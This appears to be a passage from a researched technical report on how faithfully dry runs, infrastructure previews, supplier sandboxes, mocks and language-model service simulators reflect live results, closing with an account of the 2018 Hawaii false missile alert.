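### Values that don't exist yet

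A system creates some values only when it saves an object. Kubernetes gives each new object a unique identifier and, if the user asks for one, a random name. Kubernetes' *API Overview* warns users not to rely on a dry run's values for these fields, or for the network addresses and ports that the server assigns. According to Kubernetes, the feature's designers planned to leave the identifier and the random name empty in a dry run because a value that never takes effect could confuse people.

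A missing identifier does little harm until a second step needs it. Suppose the shop's agent issues a refund and then records the refund's ID in the accounts. A dry run of the first step creates no refund, so the second step has no ID to record. If the agent makes one up, the accounting system may reject it, and the preview then shows an error that would not occur in the live run.

In Kubernetes this happens with whole objects, because the server can't accept several create or patch requests as one transaction. If a file defines a namespace and an application inside it, the dry run of the namespace succeeds but saves nothing, so the dry run of the application fails because its namespace doesn't exist. Heeffer (2022), in *Atlassian/kubectl-run by default runs with --dry-run enabled*, described being stuck on this with a deployment tool that did a dry run by default. The options were to turn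 off the dry run or to deploy the namespace and its contents separately. Deploying them separately keeps both previews, but the namespace is already live when anyone sees the second preview.

Argo CD, a program that keeps a Kubernetes cluster in line with files in a code repository, sometimes skips the dry run for an object, which then goes live without a preview. According to Argo CD's *Sync Options*, it does this automatically when the files add both a new type of object and an object of that type. If another program in the cluster creates the new type later, Argo CD can't find the type and reports an error, unless the user has added a setting that skips the dry run for missing types.

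Terraform can plan dependent steps together because it uses the placeholder `(known after apply)` for values it doesn't have yet. CloudFormation, Amazon's service for building infrastructure from a written template, does something similar in its previews, called change sets. AWS's *Example change sets for CloudFormation stacks* explains that the service labels a change "Dynamic" if it can determine the value only after the live run starts. A placeholder lets the reviewer see the dependent step, but neither the reviewer nor the target system can check the value that will replace it.

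### Processes that never start

Much of the work in Kubernetes happens after the server has saved an object. Programs called controllers watch for saved objects and act on them, for example by starting copies of an application. (Admission controllers are separate, and they do run in a dry run.) Knative's *Validating Resource Using Server-Side Dry Run*, written for users of a system that runs web services on Kubernetes, lists what the dry run leaves out:

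- Controllers do not act on the object.
- No pods, the units in which Kubernetes runs an application, start.
- Knative does not contact the outside store that holds the application's image (its packaged software) to find the exact version.
- Nothing tests whether the application is ready to answer requests.

Suppose a developer misspells the version in the image's name. The name is still valid text, so the dry run succeeds. The live request may succeed too, because the server only has to save the object. Knative looks for the image afterwards and doesn't find it. So the dry run doesn't show whether the application will run, even when the live request gets the same reply.

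Knative includes quotas among the things a dry run checks. But the server checks them only for the object in the request, and controllers later create the pods through separate requests. A request for 30 pods can therefore pass the dry run, then stall at 12 in the live run because the team has used up its memory quota.

### Limits that apply only at creation

Cloud providers also enforce limits that a preview may not test. AWS's *Update CloudFormation stacks using change sets* warns that a change set doesn't guarantee a successful update. Common causes of failed deployments, according to AWS, include missing permissions, names that must be unique but aren't, and accounts that have reached their limit for a resource.

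AWS has since made some of these checks run earlier. It added early validation to change sets on 18 November 2025, according to Classmethod's *CloudFormation Now Supports Early Validation That Detects Issues Such as Resource Conflicts* (2025). AWS's *Validate stack deployments* now lists six checks. Two, for invalid settings and for name conflicts, stop the deployment before it creates anything. The other four, including the one for quotas, only give a warning, and only if the user makes a change set first.

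One of the four checks warns about deleting a storage bucket that still contains objects, but it doesn't examine the bucket's policy, which can also prevent the deletion. The checks also skip many resource types, such as DNS records, access keys and custom resources (which run the customer's own code). They can also raise false alarms, and AWS suggests turning validation off when a known one blocks a deployment.

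#### The IaCGen study

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, measured how often a template that looks correct fails when someone deploys it. They gave six language models 153 tasks in ordinary English, covering 58 AWS services. Their system, IaCGen, put each model's CloudFormation template through three stages:

1. **Format check.** A program looks for errors in indentation, quotation marks and the like.
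2. **Schema check.** Another program compares the template with CloudFormation's rules, without creating anything.
3. **Live deployment.** IaCGen creates the resources in an AWS test account, checks that they work and removes them.

If a template failed at any stage, the model received feedback and tried again. The table shows the share of tasks for which a template had passed all three stages within a given number of attempts:

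| Attempts allowed | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.7% | 30.2% | 24.6% |
| 5 | 42.9% | 64.9% | 51.6% |
| 10 | 54.6% | 91.6% | 70.7% |
| 15 | 55.2% | 95.5% | 74.8% |

Of the templates that passed the first two stages, 42.7% failed the third. The most common error, at about 15% of the total, appeared only in that stage. In some cases the template needed a value, such as the name of a login key or a network, that nobody had supplied. In others the model had supplied a default that didn't exist in the account.

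The 42.7% figure overstates what a dry run on the real system would miss, because the study had no dry run between its second and third stages. AWS rejects a template with a missing value before it creates anything, so a change set would probably have caught the most common error. But the test was also easier than production in one respect, because the account was empty at the start of each trial and a template could not clash with existing resources.

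The models are also old, and today's would probably get far more templates right at the first attempt. Newer models still make mistakes, however. In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026), GPT-5.4 wrote configurations in which an encryption key and a log depended on each other, so Terraform could not create either one first. Terraform's static check caught that error without a deployment.

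Templates written by people fail too. Zhang and colleagues collected published templates for their test set and ran them through the same schema check. Of the 465 that passed, 200 remained after deployment testing. Common problems included missing values, missing networks and references to other infrastructure.

The models improved mainly when given the complete error message, and much less when given only the name of the stage that had failed. An agent limited to static checks never gets the messages from the third stage, and an agent with a dry run gets only some of them.

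Passing the third stage did not prove that the result was right. In a sample of 51 tasks, only about a quarter of the final templates contained all the resources and settings the task required. AWS does not reject a template for omitting some of them. A person reading the preview, or a rule written in advance, has to catch that kind of error.

A live run that fails partway can also leave the system in a state that no preview showed. Zhang and colleagues chose CloudFormation over Terraform partly because Terraform doesn't automatically roll back a failed deployment. If a Terraform plan lists ten new servers and the account reaches its limit after six, Terraform reports an error and leaves the six servers in place.

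### Changes that won't happen

Previews can also list too much. Microsoft's cloud, Azure, has a preview called what-if for infrastructure described in its Bicep language. In an example from Microsoft's *Bicep What-If*, a user edits the file for a virtual network, removing a tag and a subnet and enlarging the address range. The preview lists all three changes, along with these two lines:

```
- properties.privateEndpointVNetPolicies: "Disabled"
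+ properties.enableVmProtection:          false
```

Neither version of the file mentions the first setting. Microsoft says what-if can list a setting as deleted when the file leaves it out, even though Azure will fill in the default again during deployment. Microsoft calls such errors noise, and the first line is probably an example. The second line shows an addition, although the old file already contained the same value.

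What-if always reports a change when a setting takes its value from another resource through Bicep's `reference` function. It can't work out the value, so it compares the current value, such as `true`, with the text of the formula, and the two never match. Microsoft has made the team behind each type of resource responsible for fixing its noise, meaning false predictions, and some what-if output carries a warning about them.

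A spurious deletion in a preview does no damage by itself. But a reviewer who sees several in every preview has good reason to stop investigating them, and could then miss a real deletion because it looks the same.

What-if can also miss changes. If it can't analyse a module (a reusable part of the configuration), it may leave out everything in that module. Recent versions of Microsoft's command-line tools report this, but versions of the Azure CLI before 2.75.0 don't. What-if also stops expanding nested templates after 500 templates, 800 resource groups or five minutes, and it labels the remaining resources "Ignore". That label normally means that a resource isn't in the file and Azure won't change it, so a reviewer could easily assume the same about a resource that what-if never analysed.

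#### When an uncertain change is real

Terraform's placeholders can produce spurious changes as well. HashiCorp's *The combination of meta argument depends on with Data Resources* describes a configuration with two resources, `hero1` and `hero2`. The text in `hero2` comes from a data source, a value that Terraform reads from somewhere else. The configuration makes Terraform finish any changes to `hero1` before reading the data source.

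The user changes `hero1` from "Wonder Woman" to "Superman". Terraform can't read the data source until the live run, so it marks the text in `hero2` as unknown and plans to change both resources. During the live run it reads "Batman", the same value as before, and changes only `hero1`.

HashiCorp's other example uses the same value as the ID of `hero2`. Terraform can't change the ID of an existing resource, so the plan is to destroy `hero2` and create a new one. This time Terraform does destroy `hero2`, then reads "Batman" again and creates an identical replacement. If `hero2` were a database, its data could be lost.

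The plan was accurate in that case, but the destruction was still pointless. A reviewer who had learned from cases like the first to ignore changes marked `(known after apply)` would have approved the plan. HashiCorp recommends removing the explicit dependency unless the configuration needs it, since Terraform can usually determine the right order without it.

### Dry runs that have effects

A Terraform plan has to run code to find out what exists. According to HashiCorp's *Terraform Allows Arbitrary File Write During Init Operation*, the plan and apply commands are both meant to execute the user's configuration. HashiCorp's *Data Sources* explains that Terraform reads data sources during the plan when it can. One official plugin has a data source that runs any program on the machine, and the online marketplace Mercari warned its engineers in *Terraform CI code execution restrictions* (2022)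 that such a program already runs during the plan.

HashiCorp's *Data sources*, a guide for plugin developers, states that data sources are intended to have no side effects. This is a convention, and Terraform does not warn when a script breaks it by sending an email or writing to a database. In the HashiCorp forum thread *Terraform data external resource bash script executing while run terraform plan*, a user found that a script ran during both the plan and the apply, and wanted to stop it from running during the plan. In *Conditional run for data.external resource*, a user's script called a service that rejected a second call with the same input, and the only suggestion was to write a custom plugin.

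A side effect of the plan can also fail to carry over to the live run. *Data source side effects* describes a plugin in development that read login details during the plan and kept them in memory for later. When the apply began, the memory was empty, because the plan and the apply run as separate processes.

A team should therefore treat a plan as a program that runs with whatever access the machine has. The separate plan role described earlier would stop a script from deleting an AWS database, but not from using a payment key left on the same machine.

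A dry run that changes no data can still cost money and use up a quota. AWS says a dry run on its encryption service, KMS, costs as much as an ordinary request, counts against the same quota and appears in the customer's audit log. An agent that tests thousands of decryption requests could exhaust the quota, and AWS would then temporarily refuse real requests from the customer's applications.

### How an "if dry_run" check goes wrong

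Teams that write their own tools can create all these differences themselves. The usual way to add a dry run is to put a check in front of each action. In the refund example, the code might look like this:

```
def refund(payment, dry_run):
    if dry_run:
        print("Would refund", payment.id, payment.amount)
    else:
        amount = payment.amount - payment.already_refunded
        bank.refund(payment.id, amount)

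    email.send(payment.customer, "We have refunded your payment")
```

Both branches of this code originally used the full payment amount. A developer later noticed that some customers had already received partial refunds and corrected the live branch, but not the preview. For a $50 payment with $20 already refunded, the preview now shows $50, while the live run refunds $30. The mismatch causes no error, so each later edit can make the branches differ more.

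The other fault is in the last line. Somebody added the email later and forgot the check, so the dry run sends it too. With the faulty filter, the dry run would email 4,000 customers about a refund while reporting that the shop had issued none. The OpenShift command that deleted real images had a similar fault, in which one part of the server never received the flag.

Testing the live run wouldn't reveal either fault, because the live run is correct. Each new action needs its own check, which a developer has to remember.

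#### One path and one final component

The remedy is to separate deciding from doing. One function works out what should happen and returns a list of effects. A single final component then prints the list or carries it out:

```
def plan_refund(payment):
    amount = payment.amount - payment.already_refunded
    return [
        Refund(payment.id, amount),
        Email(payment.customer, "We have refunded your payment"),
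    ]

def finish(effects, live):
    for effect in effects:
        if live:
            perform(effect)      # stops here if the effect fails
        else:
            print(effect)
```

Both modes now use the same calculation, so a correction to the amount appears in both. The code checks for live mode only once. If a developer adds a text message to the list, the dry run automatically includes it in the preview without sending it.

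Kubernetes follows this pattern for its main effect, because only the storage code checks whether to save the result. Side effects in admission controllers, which run earlier, were harder to prevent. For example, one built-in controller automatically creates missing namespaces, and without modification it could have created a real one during a dry run. To guard against gaps, the developers also wrote tests that cover every known type of Kubernetes object, according to the Kubernetes project.

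Nothing in this pattern's code stops a developer from calling `email.send` directly inside `plan_refund`. A team can give the bank and email credentials only to the final component, so that a stray call from anywhere else fails. That component is then an executor like those in the case for separate credentials.

Actions that depend on earlier results also need extra work. If the email should include the refund's ID, the list can hold a placeholder, and the final component can fill it in after the bank replies. But if the bank's reply determines the next action, the program can't list every action in advance. It has to stop after the first action and produce a new list for approval.

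### Measuring how faithful a preview is

The documentation from Microsoft, HashiCorp and AWS explains how these errors arise but doesn't give their rates, and the rates would vary with what a team builds. A team can measure its own by saving each preview and comparing it with what the live run did. Two kinds of error matter:

```
missed rate   = changes made but not previewed / all changes made
spurious rate = changes previewed but not made / all changes previewed
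```

A change here means the creation or deletion of an object, or one setting of one object and its new value. If the preview shows a refund of $50 and the live run pays $30, the preview has one spurious change and one missed change. Random names and creation times should count as matching even when their values differ, or every preview would score badly.

| Case | Changes previewed | Changes made | Missed | Spurious |
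|---|---|---|---|---|
| HashiCorp's first example | 2 | 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| HashiCorp's needless replacement | 3 | The same 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 40 full refunds with the scattered checks | 40 refunds | 40 refunds and 40 emails | 40 of 80 | 0 of 40 |
| The same refunds with one path, when the bank refuses one | 40 refunds and 40 emails | 39 refunds and 39 emails | 0 of 78 | 2 of 80 |

The rates should be kept separate because the errors cause different harm. A missed change takes effect without review, while a spurious one wastes the reviewer's time and makes the next warning harder to trust. A single average would hide which problem a team has. The needless replacement gets a perfect score because the score reflects only how accurate the preview was, not whether the change was a good idea.

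With scattered checks, the dry run also sent 40 emails, which neither rate includes. A team can count such effects by comparing the system before and after the dry run alone, and there should be none.

The record of the live run must come from the system, not from the tool's success message. *RIVA* (2026), a study of how infrastructure departs from its written configuration, notes that a tool can create a resource with missing or incorrect settings and report no error. The team should also wait for controllers to finish, or the record will miss their changes.

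A quick test is to run `terraform plan` again after the apply. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (2025) uses this test on repaired configurations and accepts a repair only if the new plan contains no changes apart from the imports it needs. An empty plan is weaker evidence that the first preview was accurate, because it shows that the infrastructure matches the configuration but not that the preview listed every step Terraform took. For example, a new plan would probably be empty after HashiCorp's needless replacement, even though Terraform had destroyed a resource.

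Averages can also hide the worst errors. If a live run makes 100 changes and the preview omits only the deletion of a database, the missed rate is 1%. Teams should therefore keep a separate count of deletions, payments and other changes that are hard to undo.

If a team compares *N* similar runs and finds no missed changes, the true share of runs with a missed change could still be as high as about 3/*N*, at the 95% confidence level. That upper limit is about 10% after 30 runs and 1% after 300.

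The comparison also covers only approved previews. If reviewers reject previews with strange deletions, the spurious deletions among them are not counted, so the measured rate is too low. Applying some of the rejected changes to a disposable copy of the system would show how many of those deletions were real.

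## How closely mock services and simulated tools match the real ones

Many services offer no dry run, so developers have to test an action by sending the request to a substitute. The service's provider may offer a sandbox, as Stripe does. If not, the developer can write a mock, a small program that imitates the service's replies, or have a language model generate a reply to each request.

A Kubernetes dry run uses the real server's code and data, but a mock service or simulated tool has its own, so any part of its result can be wrong, including parts that a dry run would get right.

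### What suppliers' sandboxes leave out

Stripe's sandbox returns simulated payments and refunds, but no bank or card network takes part. Developers choose the outcome themselves by using special card numbers, some of which always fail. They can therefore test how an agent handles a declined card, but not whether a particular customer's card will be declined. Stripe's *Testing use cases* gives other differences:

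- Stripe doesn't email customers by default, so paying an invoice sends no receipt.
- Its identity-checking product doesn't verify anyone.
- Disputes are more complicated in live mode.
- Developers can't test IC+ pricing, under which a business pays the card network's cost for each transaction plus a fee to Stripe.

A sandbox's settings can also differ from the live account's. When a developer copies the live settings into a new sandbox, Stripe leaves out email domains and some of the addresses to which it sends notifications, according to Stripe's *Sandbox settings*. The developer has to add these again to test them.

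The "test mode" sandbox that comes with every Stripe account shares some settings with live mode, so someone who changes a setting during a test may also change it for real customers. For new projects, Stripe recommends its general sandboxes, which have completely separate settings.

A sandbox can also be stricter than the real service. In Amazon Pay, a shop can reserve a customer's money and collect it later. According to Amazon's *Differences between environments*, the live service cancels the reservation after 30 days, but the sandbox cancels it after two to make testing easier. An agent that collects the money on the fifth day would fail in the sandbox but succeed in the live run.

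#### Paper trading

Alpaca's paper trading sends no orders to an exchange, and Alpaca warns that it leaves out several things that affect real trades:

- market impact, or how the order itself moves the price
- slippage, or how far the price moves before the order arrives
- the order's place in the queue behind other traders' orders
- regulatory fees and dividends.

The simulation also doesn't compare the size of an order with the number of shares on offer. Suppose an agent orders 10,000 shares when sellers are offering only 500 at the best price of $20.00. Paper trading can fill the whole order at $20.00. In the live market, the agent would have to buy the other 9,500 at higher prices. If those shares average $20.10, the live order costs $950 more than the simulated one. Paper trading does fill orders only in part 10% of the time, but it chooses those orders at random.

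Simulated results for small orders are probably much closer to live ones. In *Paper Trading market orders fill delay*, a thread on Alpaca's forum, an employee compared paper and live trading. Most orders filled in under 10 milliseconds in both, with a live median of 7. The main difference was that very few live orders filled in parts.

The simulation is therefore least accurate for unusually large orders, and accidental ones are among the mistakes a trader would most want a preview to reveal. If an agent accidentally adds two zeros to an order, paper trading could fill it at a price the real market would never give. Paper trading at Interactive Brokers has a similar limit because it simulates trades using only the best prices on offer.

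None of these suppliers publishes how often its sandbox and live service give different results. Alpaca suggests trading small amounts of real money to find what the simulation misses. A shop could do the same by issuing one of its 40 refunds and checking the result before it issues the rest.

### How ClawsBench checked its mocks

Hand-written mocks are usually much simpler than a supplier's sandbox. A developer has to choose and program every behaviour, so most mocks cover only the common, successful replies. *MockMaster* (Asif, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) describes hand-written mocks as brittle and costly to maintain.

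Li, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *CLAWSBENCH*, took much more care. They wanted to test agents on office work without risking anyone's real email, so they built mocks of Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Docs, Google Drive and Slack. They checked each mock in four steps:

1. They sent requests to a real account and saved the responses.
2. They sent the same requests to the mock and compared the responses at every level, including which fields were present, what type of value each one held and what else the request changed.
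3. They turned the comparisons into 328 automated tests.
4. They kept a list of which operations the mock supported and which had recordings and tests.

They also kept a log of every surprising behaviour they found in the real services:

| Service | Operations in the mock | Recorded responses | Surprising behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 62 of 67 | 33 | 12 |
| Google Calendar | 38 of 38 | 31 | 13 |
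| Google Docs | 3 of 3 | 6 | 16 |
| Google Drive | 41 of 57 | 42 | 9 |
| Slack | 45 of 83 | 57 | 15 |
| Total | 189 of 248 | 169 | 65 |

Google Docs has only three operations but produced the most surprises, so a small service isn't necessarily easy to imitate.

The comparisons revealed 11 recurring kinds of bug in the mocks, which the researchers fixed before testing any agents. In the most common kind, a mock returned a whole object after a change, while the real service returned only a few of its fields. An agent that relied on one of the extra fields would have worked in the mock and failed in the live run. Some mocks also changed the wrong things in response to a request.

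Li and colleagues left two known differences between their mocks and the real services. The mock calendar always includes certain details about an event's creator and organiser, which the real one sometimes omits. The mock Google Docs handles comments and permissions itself, whereas Google handles them through Drive. These differences matter little when comparing agents with each other, but an agent could successfully send a permission change to the mock's Docs address in a dry run, then fail in the live run because the real service has no such address.

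The mock lacks 38 of Slack's operations, which could cause a more dangerous problem. If an agent tries one of them by mistake, the mock returns an error and nothing happens, but the real Slack might carry it out.

The automated tests compare the structure of responses more than their values, and many operations have no recording. Gmail has 33 recordings for 62 operations, so at least 29 have none. The 65 surprises are only the ones the researchers found, so they don't show how often the mocks would be wrong on a new request.

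### Simulated services: matching structure and matching values

A language model that takes the place of a service during tests can answer requests that no developer anticipated. In *MIRAGE* (Zhang, 2026), the model answers each request as it arrives and can use the service's source code, the code of the program that calls the service, and summaries of past traffic.

Zhang compared the model's replies with those of real services in 110 scenarios, using two standards:

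- **Structure.** The simulated service returns the same status codes in the same order, and its replies have the same fields and types of value.
- **Values.** The values that the calling program reads must also be right, such as an error message, a converted amount or whether a payment was approved. Times and random IDs may differ.

A program judged the clear cases under the second standard. Two language models, Claude Opus and GPT-5.5, judged the rest, and a person decided when the two models disagreed. The simulator's main results came from Claude Sonnet, so GPT-5.5 was the only judging model from a different developer.

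| Method | Structure matches | Values match too |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying recorded responses | 11% | 0% |
| Building rules from recorded traffic | 13% | 1% |
| Adapting the most similar recorded response | 37% | 7% |
| Model without the service's source code | 33% | 18% |
| Model without source code, but with one example response for each operation | 77% | 40% |
| Model with the source code | 99% | 93% |

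One of the services declines any payment above $100. When a test sent a payment of $100.01, the replay tool approved it, because the recordings contained no declined payments. The model that could read the source code found the limit there.

The results for recordings look worse than they would in everyday use because Zhang designed many of the scenarios to test errors and unusual cases that the recordings didn't contain. For two of the three systems, the recorded traffic also lacked the contents of the responses.

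Without the source code, the model did well only when it could work out the service's behaviour from how other programs used it. It matched every value for one shopping cart, but only 9% of scenarios for a service that held existing user accounts, because it couldn't see the accounts.

Stronger models helped little. Zhang gave two of them the 90 scenarios that the original model had failed without source code, and together they solved only 11. When Zhang added one example response for each operation, the original model matched the structure in 56 of the remaining 79.

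A shop can't read Stripe's source code, so the 18% and 40% figures are more relevant to its refunds than the 93% figure. A team that has a service's source code can often run a disposable copy of the service instead of simulating it. The simulator is still useful when the copy would need databases and other services that are hard to set up. Running the whole set of tests with the simulator costs $0.16 to $0.82 per service, and each request takes about 1.5 to 3 seconds.

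### EnvSimBench: right replies, wrong records

A simulated service can give the right reply and still keep the wrong records. For example, it might confirm a refund without reducing the shop's balance. Zhang's scenarios contained fewer than two requests on average, so such mistakes had little chance to show up in a later reply.

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) directly tests how well language models predict the effect of tool calls on an environment's records. Its 400 cases come from 167 small software environments, such as systems for lending equipment or managing tasks. In each case, a model receives the current records, a tool call and the tool's code, and must predict the tool's reply and every change to the records. The researchers ran the code to get the correct answer, and counted a prediction as right only if every field matched exactly.

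They tested seven models. The table shows how often the predicted records were right:

| Fields that the action changes | Cases | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Range across the seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100% | 99–100% |
| 1 or 2 | 50 | 22% | 22–50% |
| 3 to 6 | 200 | 8.5% | 8.5–17.5% |
| 7 to 12 | 50 | 4% | 4–28% |

All seven models almost always recognised when an action would change nothing, but each was right less than half the time when an action changed three or more fields. Six of the seven did slightly better on changes to 7 to 12 fields than on changes to 3 to 6. The large changes the models got right usually repeated a simple pattern, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a booking calendar.

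The simulated replies were much more accurate than the predicted records. For actions that changed five fields, GLM-5 gave the right reply in 45 of 50 cases but predicted the right records in only one of them. Anyone who read only the replies would have thought the simulation worked well.

Some mistakes contradicted information the model had just received. In one case, the records listed a task as "in progress", but DeepSeek-V3.2 refused to complete it, saying it was "already completed". In another, four models rejected three valid wildlife sightings for reasons that appear nowhere in the code. Three of those models objected to valid latitudes such as 38.75. In a dry run, such an error would lead the reviewer to expect no change, although the live run would make one.

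#### How much the strict scoring matters

Exact matching is a harsh standard because some fields contain values that no model could predict, such as the exact time the tool ran. In one case, Qwen3.5 identified all five fields that would change but failed because its predicted time was 34 seconds off.

Depending on the model, 23% to 28% of the failures on three or more fields included such a value. GPT-5.4 was right in 48 of those 250 cases, or 19%. If it had got everything else right in every failure that involved an unknowable value, its score would rise to about 42%. The scoring could explain at most that increase, and more than half of the predictions would still be wrong.

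#### Whether reasoning helps

The main results come from models that answered without reasoning first. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues repeated the test with reasoning turned on. DeepSeek-V3.2, which had been the weakest model, improved from 10% to 19% on actions that change something. The other models gained at most about two percentage points, and the best score was under 25%.

A larger test, reported in another appendix, used 100 cases for each number of changed fields. The models were right 53% to 81% of the time for one field, 22% to 39% for two and 1% to 6% for five. Accuracy rose somewhat at seven fields, but at twelve no model scored above 10%. The sharp drop in the smaller test was therefore not due to chance.

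The researchers also trained a small model specifically to predict changes. It was right for 58% of actions that changed one or two fields, beating all seven larger models, but for only 2% of actions that changed five.

The seven models include GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. More capable models have come out since and would probably make fewer mistakes in following the code, but they still couldn't know the exact time of a future live run or the contents of records they haven't been shown.

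#### Why Zhang's results look so much better

Zhang's simulator also read the source code, yet it matched the real service in 93% of scenarios. One reason is that Zhang checked only what the calling program could see and allowed times and IDs to differ, while Liu and colleagues checked every stored field. Their models did better when judged on replies alone, getting up to 80.5% exactly right. The mix of cases also differed, with three-quarters of theirs changing the records.

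How closely a mock service must match the real one in a dry run depends on how many actions the agent rehearses. For a single request, a correct reply may be enough. If later actions depend on the first, the simulated records must also be correct.

### Why errors in changes matter most

A simulator that is accurate only when nothing changes is accurate where the risk is lowest.

A simulator's overall accuracy can hide frequent errors on requests that change something. Suppose 90% of an agent's requests only read data and 10% change something. If the simulator is always right about reads but right about only 20% of changes, its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 20% = 92%, even though it gets four out of five changes wrong.

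Wrong records also cause later errors. Suppose the shop has a $50,000 balance with its payment company, which refuses refunds once the balance runs out. A simulator that confirms each refund without reducing the balance would approve all 4,000 faulty refunds, worth $200,000 in total. In the live run, the company would refuse refunds after the first 1,000, so the simulator's first 1,000 replies would be right and the other 3,000 wrong.

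A simulator can also cause errors that wouldn't occur with the real service. If it doesn't mark a payment as refunded, an agent that runs its filter again will find the same payment and propose a second refund. The developer may then spend time trying to fix this in the agent.

A team that measures a simulator should report its accuracy separately for actions that change records, and should check both the records and the reply after each one.

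### Agents that imagine the result themselves

The easiest substitute is to ask the agent what would happen. Some agents do this before every step: they predict the result of each possible action, then choose the action with the best predicted result.

Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, tested whether previewing the results of actions helps an agent choose among them. Three open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters played a text game in which an agent finds and moves household objects. At each of 1,590 decisions, the agent chose among four actions, one of which was impossible at that moment. The researchers compared the agent's choices when it had no preview, when it imagined the results itself, and when it saw the real results from the game.

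Previews showing real results raised the share of correct choices by 8 to 11 percentage points, while previews the models imagined themselves changed it by 1.2 points at most. The models did use the previews, since false results made their choices worse, but the ones they imagined contained no new information.

The smallest model, Llama-8B, predicted success for 86% of impossible actions. The two larger models did so for 25% and 27%, but the failures they predicted correctly were mostly ones they would have avoided anyway.

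Imagining results did help over whole games. Qwen-27B, one of the larger models, won 81.3% of games without it and 90.3% with it, about as many as with real results. Yet its predictions were often wrong. When the model followed a prediction about where an object was, the object was there only 32% of the time. A simple reminder of what the agent had already seen produced two-thirds of the gain. Chen and Chen conclude that imagining results mainly reminds the agent of what it already knows.

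The study covers one simple game and models much weaker than today's best. But it gives a reason not to count an agent's own prediction as a dry run. If the agent has misunderstood something, its prediction will probably contain the same misunderstanding. In the refund example, an agent that believes its filter is correct would predict 40 refunds.

When the researchers corrected only the models' predictions of whether each imagined action was possible, the share of correct choices rose by 5.2 points for Llama-8B and by about 2 points for the larger models. This suggests that a shallow dry run, such as an AWS permission check, can be more useful to an agent than its own detailed prediction.

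### Keeping a mock up to date

Services change, so a mock that is accurate today may not be accurate in six months. Recorded responses let a team notice the difference:

1. The team sends a fixed set of requests to a real account that it keeps for testing, and saves the responses.
2. It sends the same requests to the mock and compares the results.
3. It repeats both steps regularly. If the new recordings differ from the old ones, the service has changed, and the team may need to update the mock.

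Li and colleagues can run this whole process with a single command. They made or renewed all their recordings within two weeks of testing the agents.

When an action changes data, the team should also read that data back from the service and record the result. After a test refund, for example, it could request the payment, the balance and the list of refunds. Otherwise it checks only the reply to the action, which simulators tend to get right.

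If the shop records responses from Stripe's sandbox, its mock will differ from live mode wherever the sandbox does. To avoid that, the shop would have to record live responses by making a few small payments with its own card and refunding them.

In a contract test, developers use a tool such as Pact to send a written list of requests to the real service and compare its replies with those a program expects. According to Zhang, this detects missing fields and changed types, but covers only the interactions someone thought to include. Suppose a contract contains one approved payment of $50. If the service lowers its limit from $100 to $80, the test still passes, even though a mock that approves a $90 payment is now wrong.

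MockMaster, by Asif and colleagues, generates mock replies from the service's written specification. A language model suggests values for each part of a reply, and MockMaster combines them in many ways and adds errors and timeouts. It can produce replies that the specification allows but the current service has never given. In one example, a program that rents out beach equipment checks the forecast for storms and wind. A generated forecast of sunshine with dangerous surf reveals that the rental program doesn't check for surf early enough.

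In tests on ten programs, MockMaster found 119 different server errors at an average cost of less than $0.20 per program. It can prepare a program for changes that a supplier has not made yet. But it only shows replies a service might give, and the real reply to a particular request may differ, so a reviewer can't use it to preview 40 refunds.

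## What incidents show about separation in practice

A test environment protects the real system only while test actions stay inside it. In Hawaii in 2018 and in three later cases involving coding agents, an action taken during a drill, a development session or a test reached real people or real data.

### The Hawaii missile alert

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency warned the whole state by phone, television and radio that a ballistic missile was on its way. The message told people to take shelter and said it was not a drill. There was no missile, and the agency had been running a drill. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction over the same systems, according to the US Federal Communications Commission's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* (2018).

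*False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) presents the FCC's preliminary findings and explains how the drill should have gone. A supervisor phones the warning officers, pretending to be the US military's Pacific Command. The officers work through a checklist and finish by sending a test message to a gateway at FEMA, the federal emergency agency, which does not pass it on to the public.

During the drill, the officers only pretended to do most of the steps. For the sirens, one of them announced that they were on. *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018), the state's own inquiry, includes a checklist that marks the siren step "Simulated" but the alert step "Actual". An officer used the real alert software for the alert step, and only the choice of message kept the drill from reaching the public.

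The software offered "Test missile alert" and "Missile alert" in the same menu, and one log-in gave access to both. After either choice, it asked "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" without showing the message text again. An officer who had confirmed tests in drills would see the same question before a live alert.

That morning the officer chose the live alert and clicked "yes". In a written statement, the officer said they had believed the attack was real. The supervisor's recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also included "this is not a drill", a phrase from the script for a real attack. The officer reported hearing only "this is not a drill", while the others on duty understood that it was an exercise. The officer refused to speak to the FCC, so Wiley could not rule out that the officer had simply chosen the wrong menu item by mistake.

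The two explanations call for different safeguards. Clearer separation would probably have prevented a slip. Wiley found that other agencies commonly put live alerts in a separate application or behind a separate address at log-in, and some software marks the test version with colours or watermarks. But an officer who believed a missile was coming would have opened the live application on purpose, and would also have confirmed the prompt Oliveira recommended, which names a "Real World Ballistic Missile Alert".

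The agency also couldn't take away the officers' live credentials during drills, because a real attack might come at any time and leave them only minutes to warn people. Requiring a second person's approval would guard against the error under either explanation. McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, told a US Senate committee that a second officer's sign-off would have prevented the alert, because only one officer thought the attack was real. Oliveira proposed that the software require a supervisor's password, which is in effect a separate live credential that someone else holds.

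The agency held six missile drills in the eight days before the false alert, the Associated Press (2018) reported. The FCC concluded that such frequent drills without proper safeguards made a false alert more likely. In the formula from the refund example, the agency was raising *n*, the number of dry runs, without lowering *q*, the chance that one goes live. Oliveira counted 26 successful practices of the checklist, but even if all the drills were alike, that record is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 11% per drill.

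The agency could not recall the message once it was sent. At about 8:12 it issued a cancellation, which stopped the alert from reaching more devices but included no notice that the alert was false. Staff had no template for a correction and wrongly believed they had to consult FEMA before sending one. They posted on social media at 8:20 and sent the correction to phones and broadcasters at 8:45.

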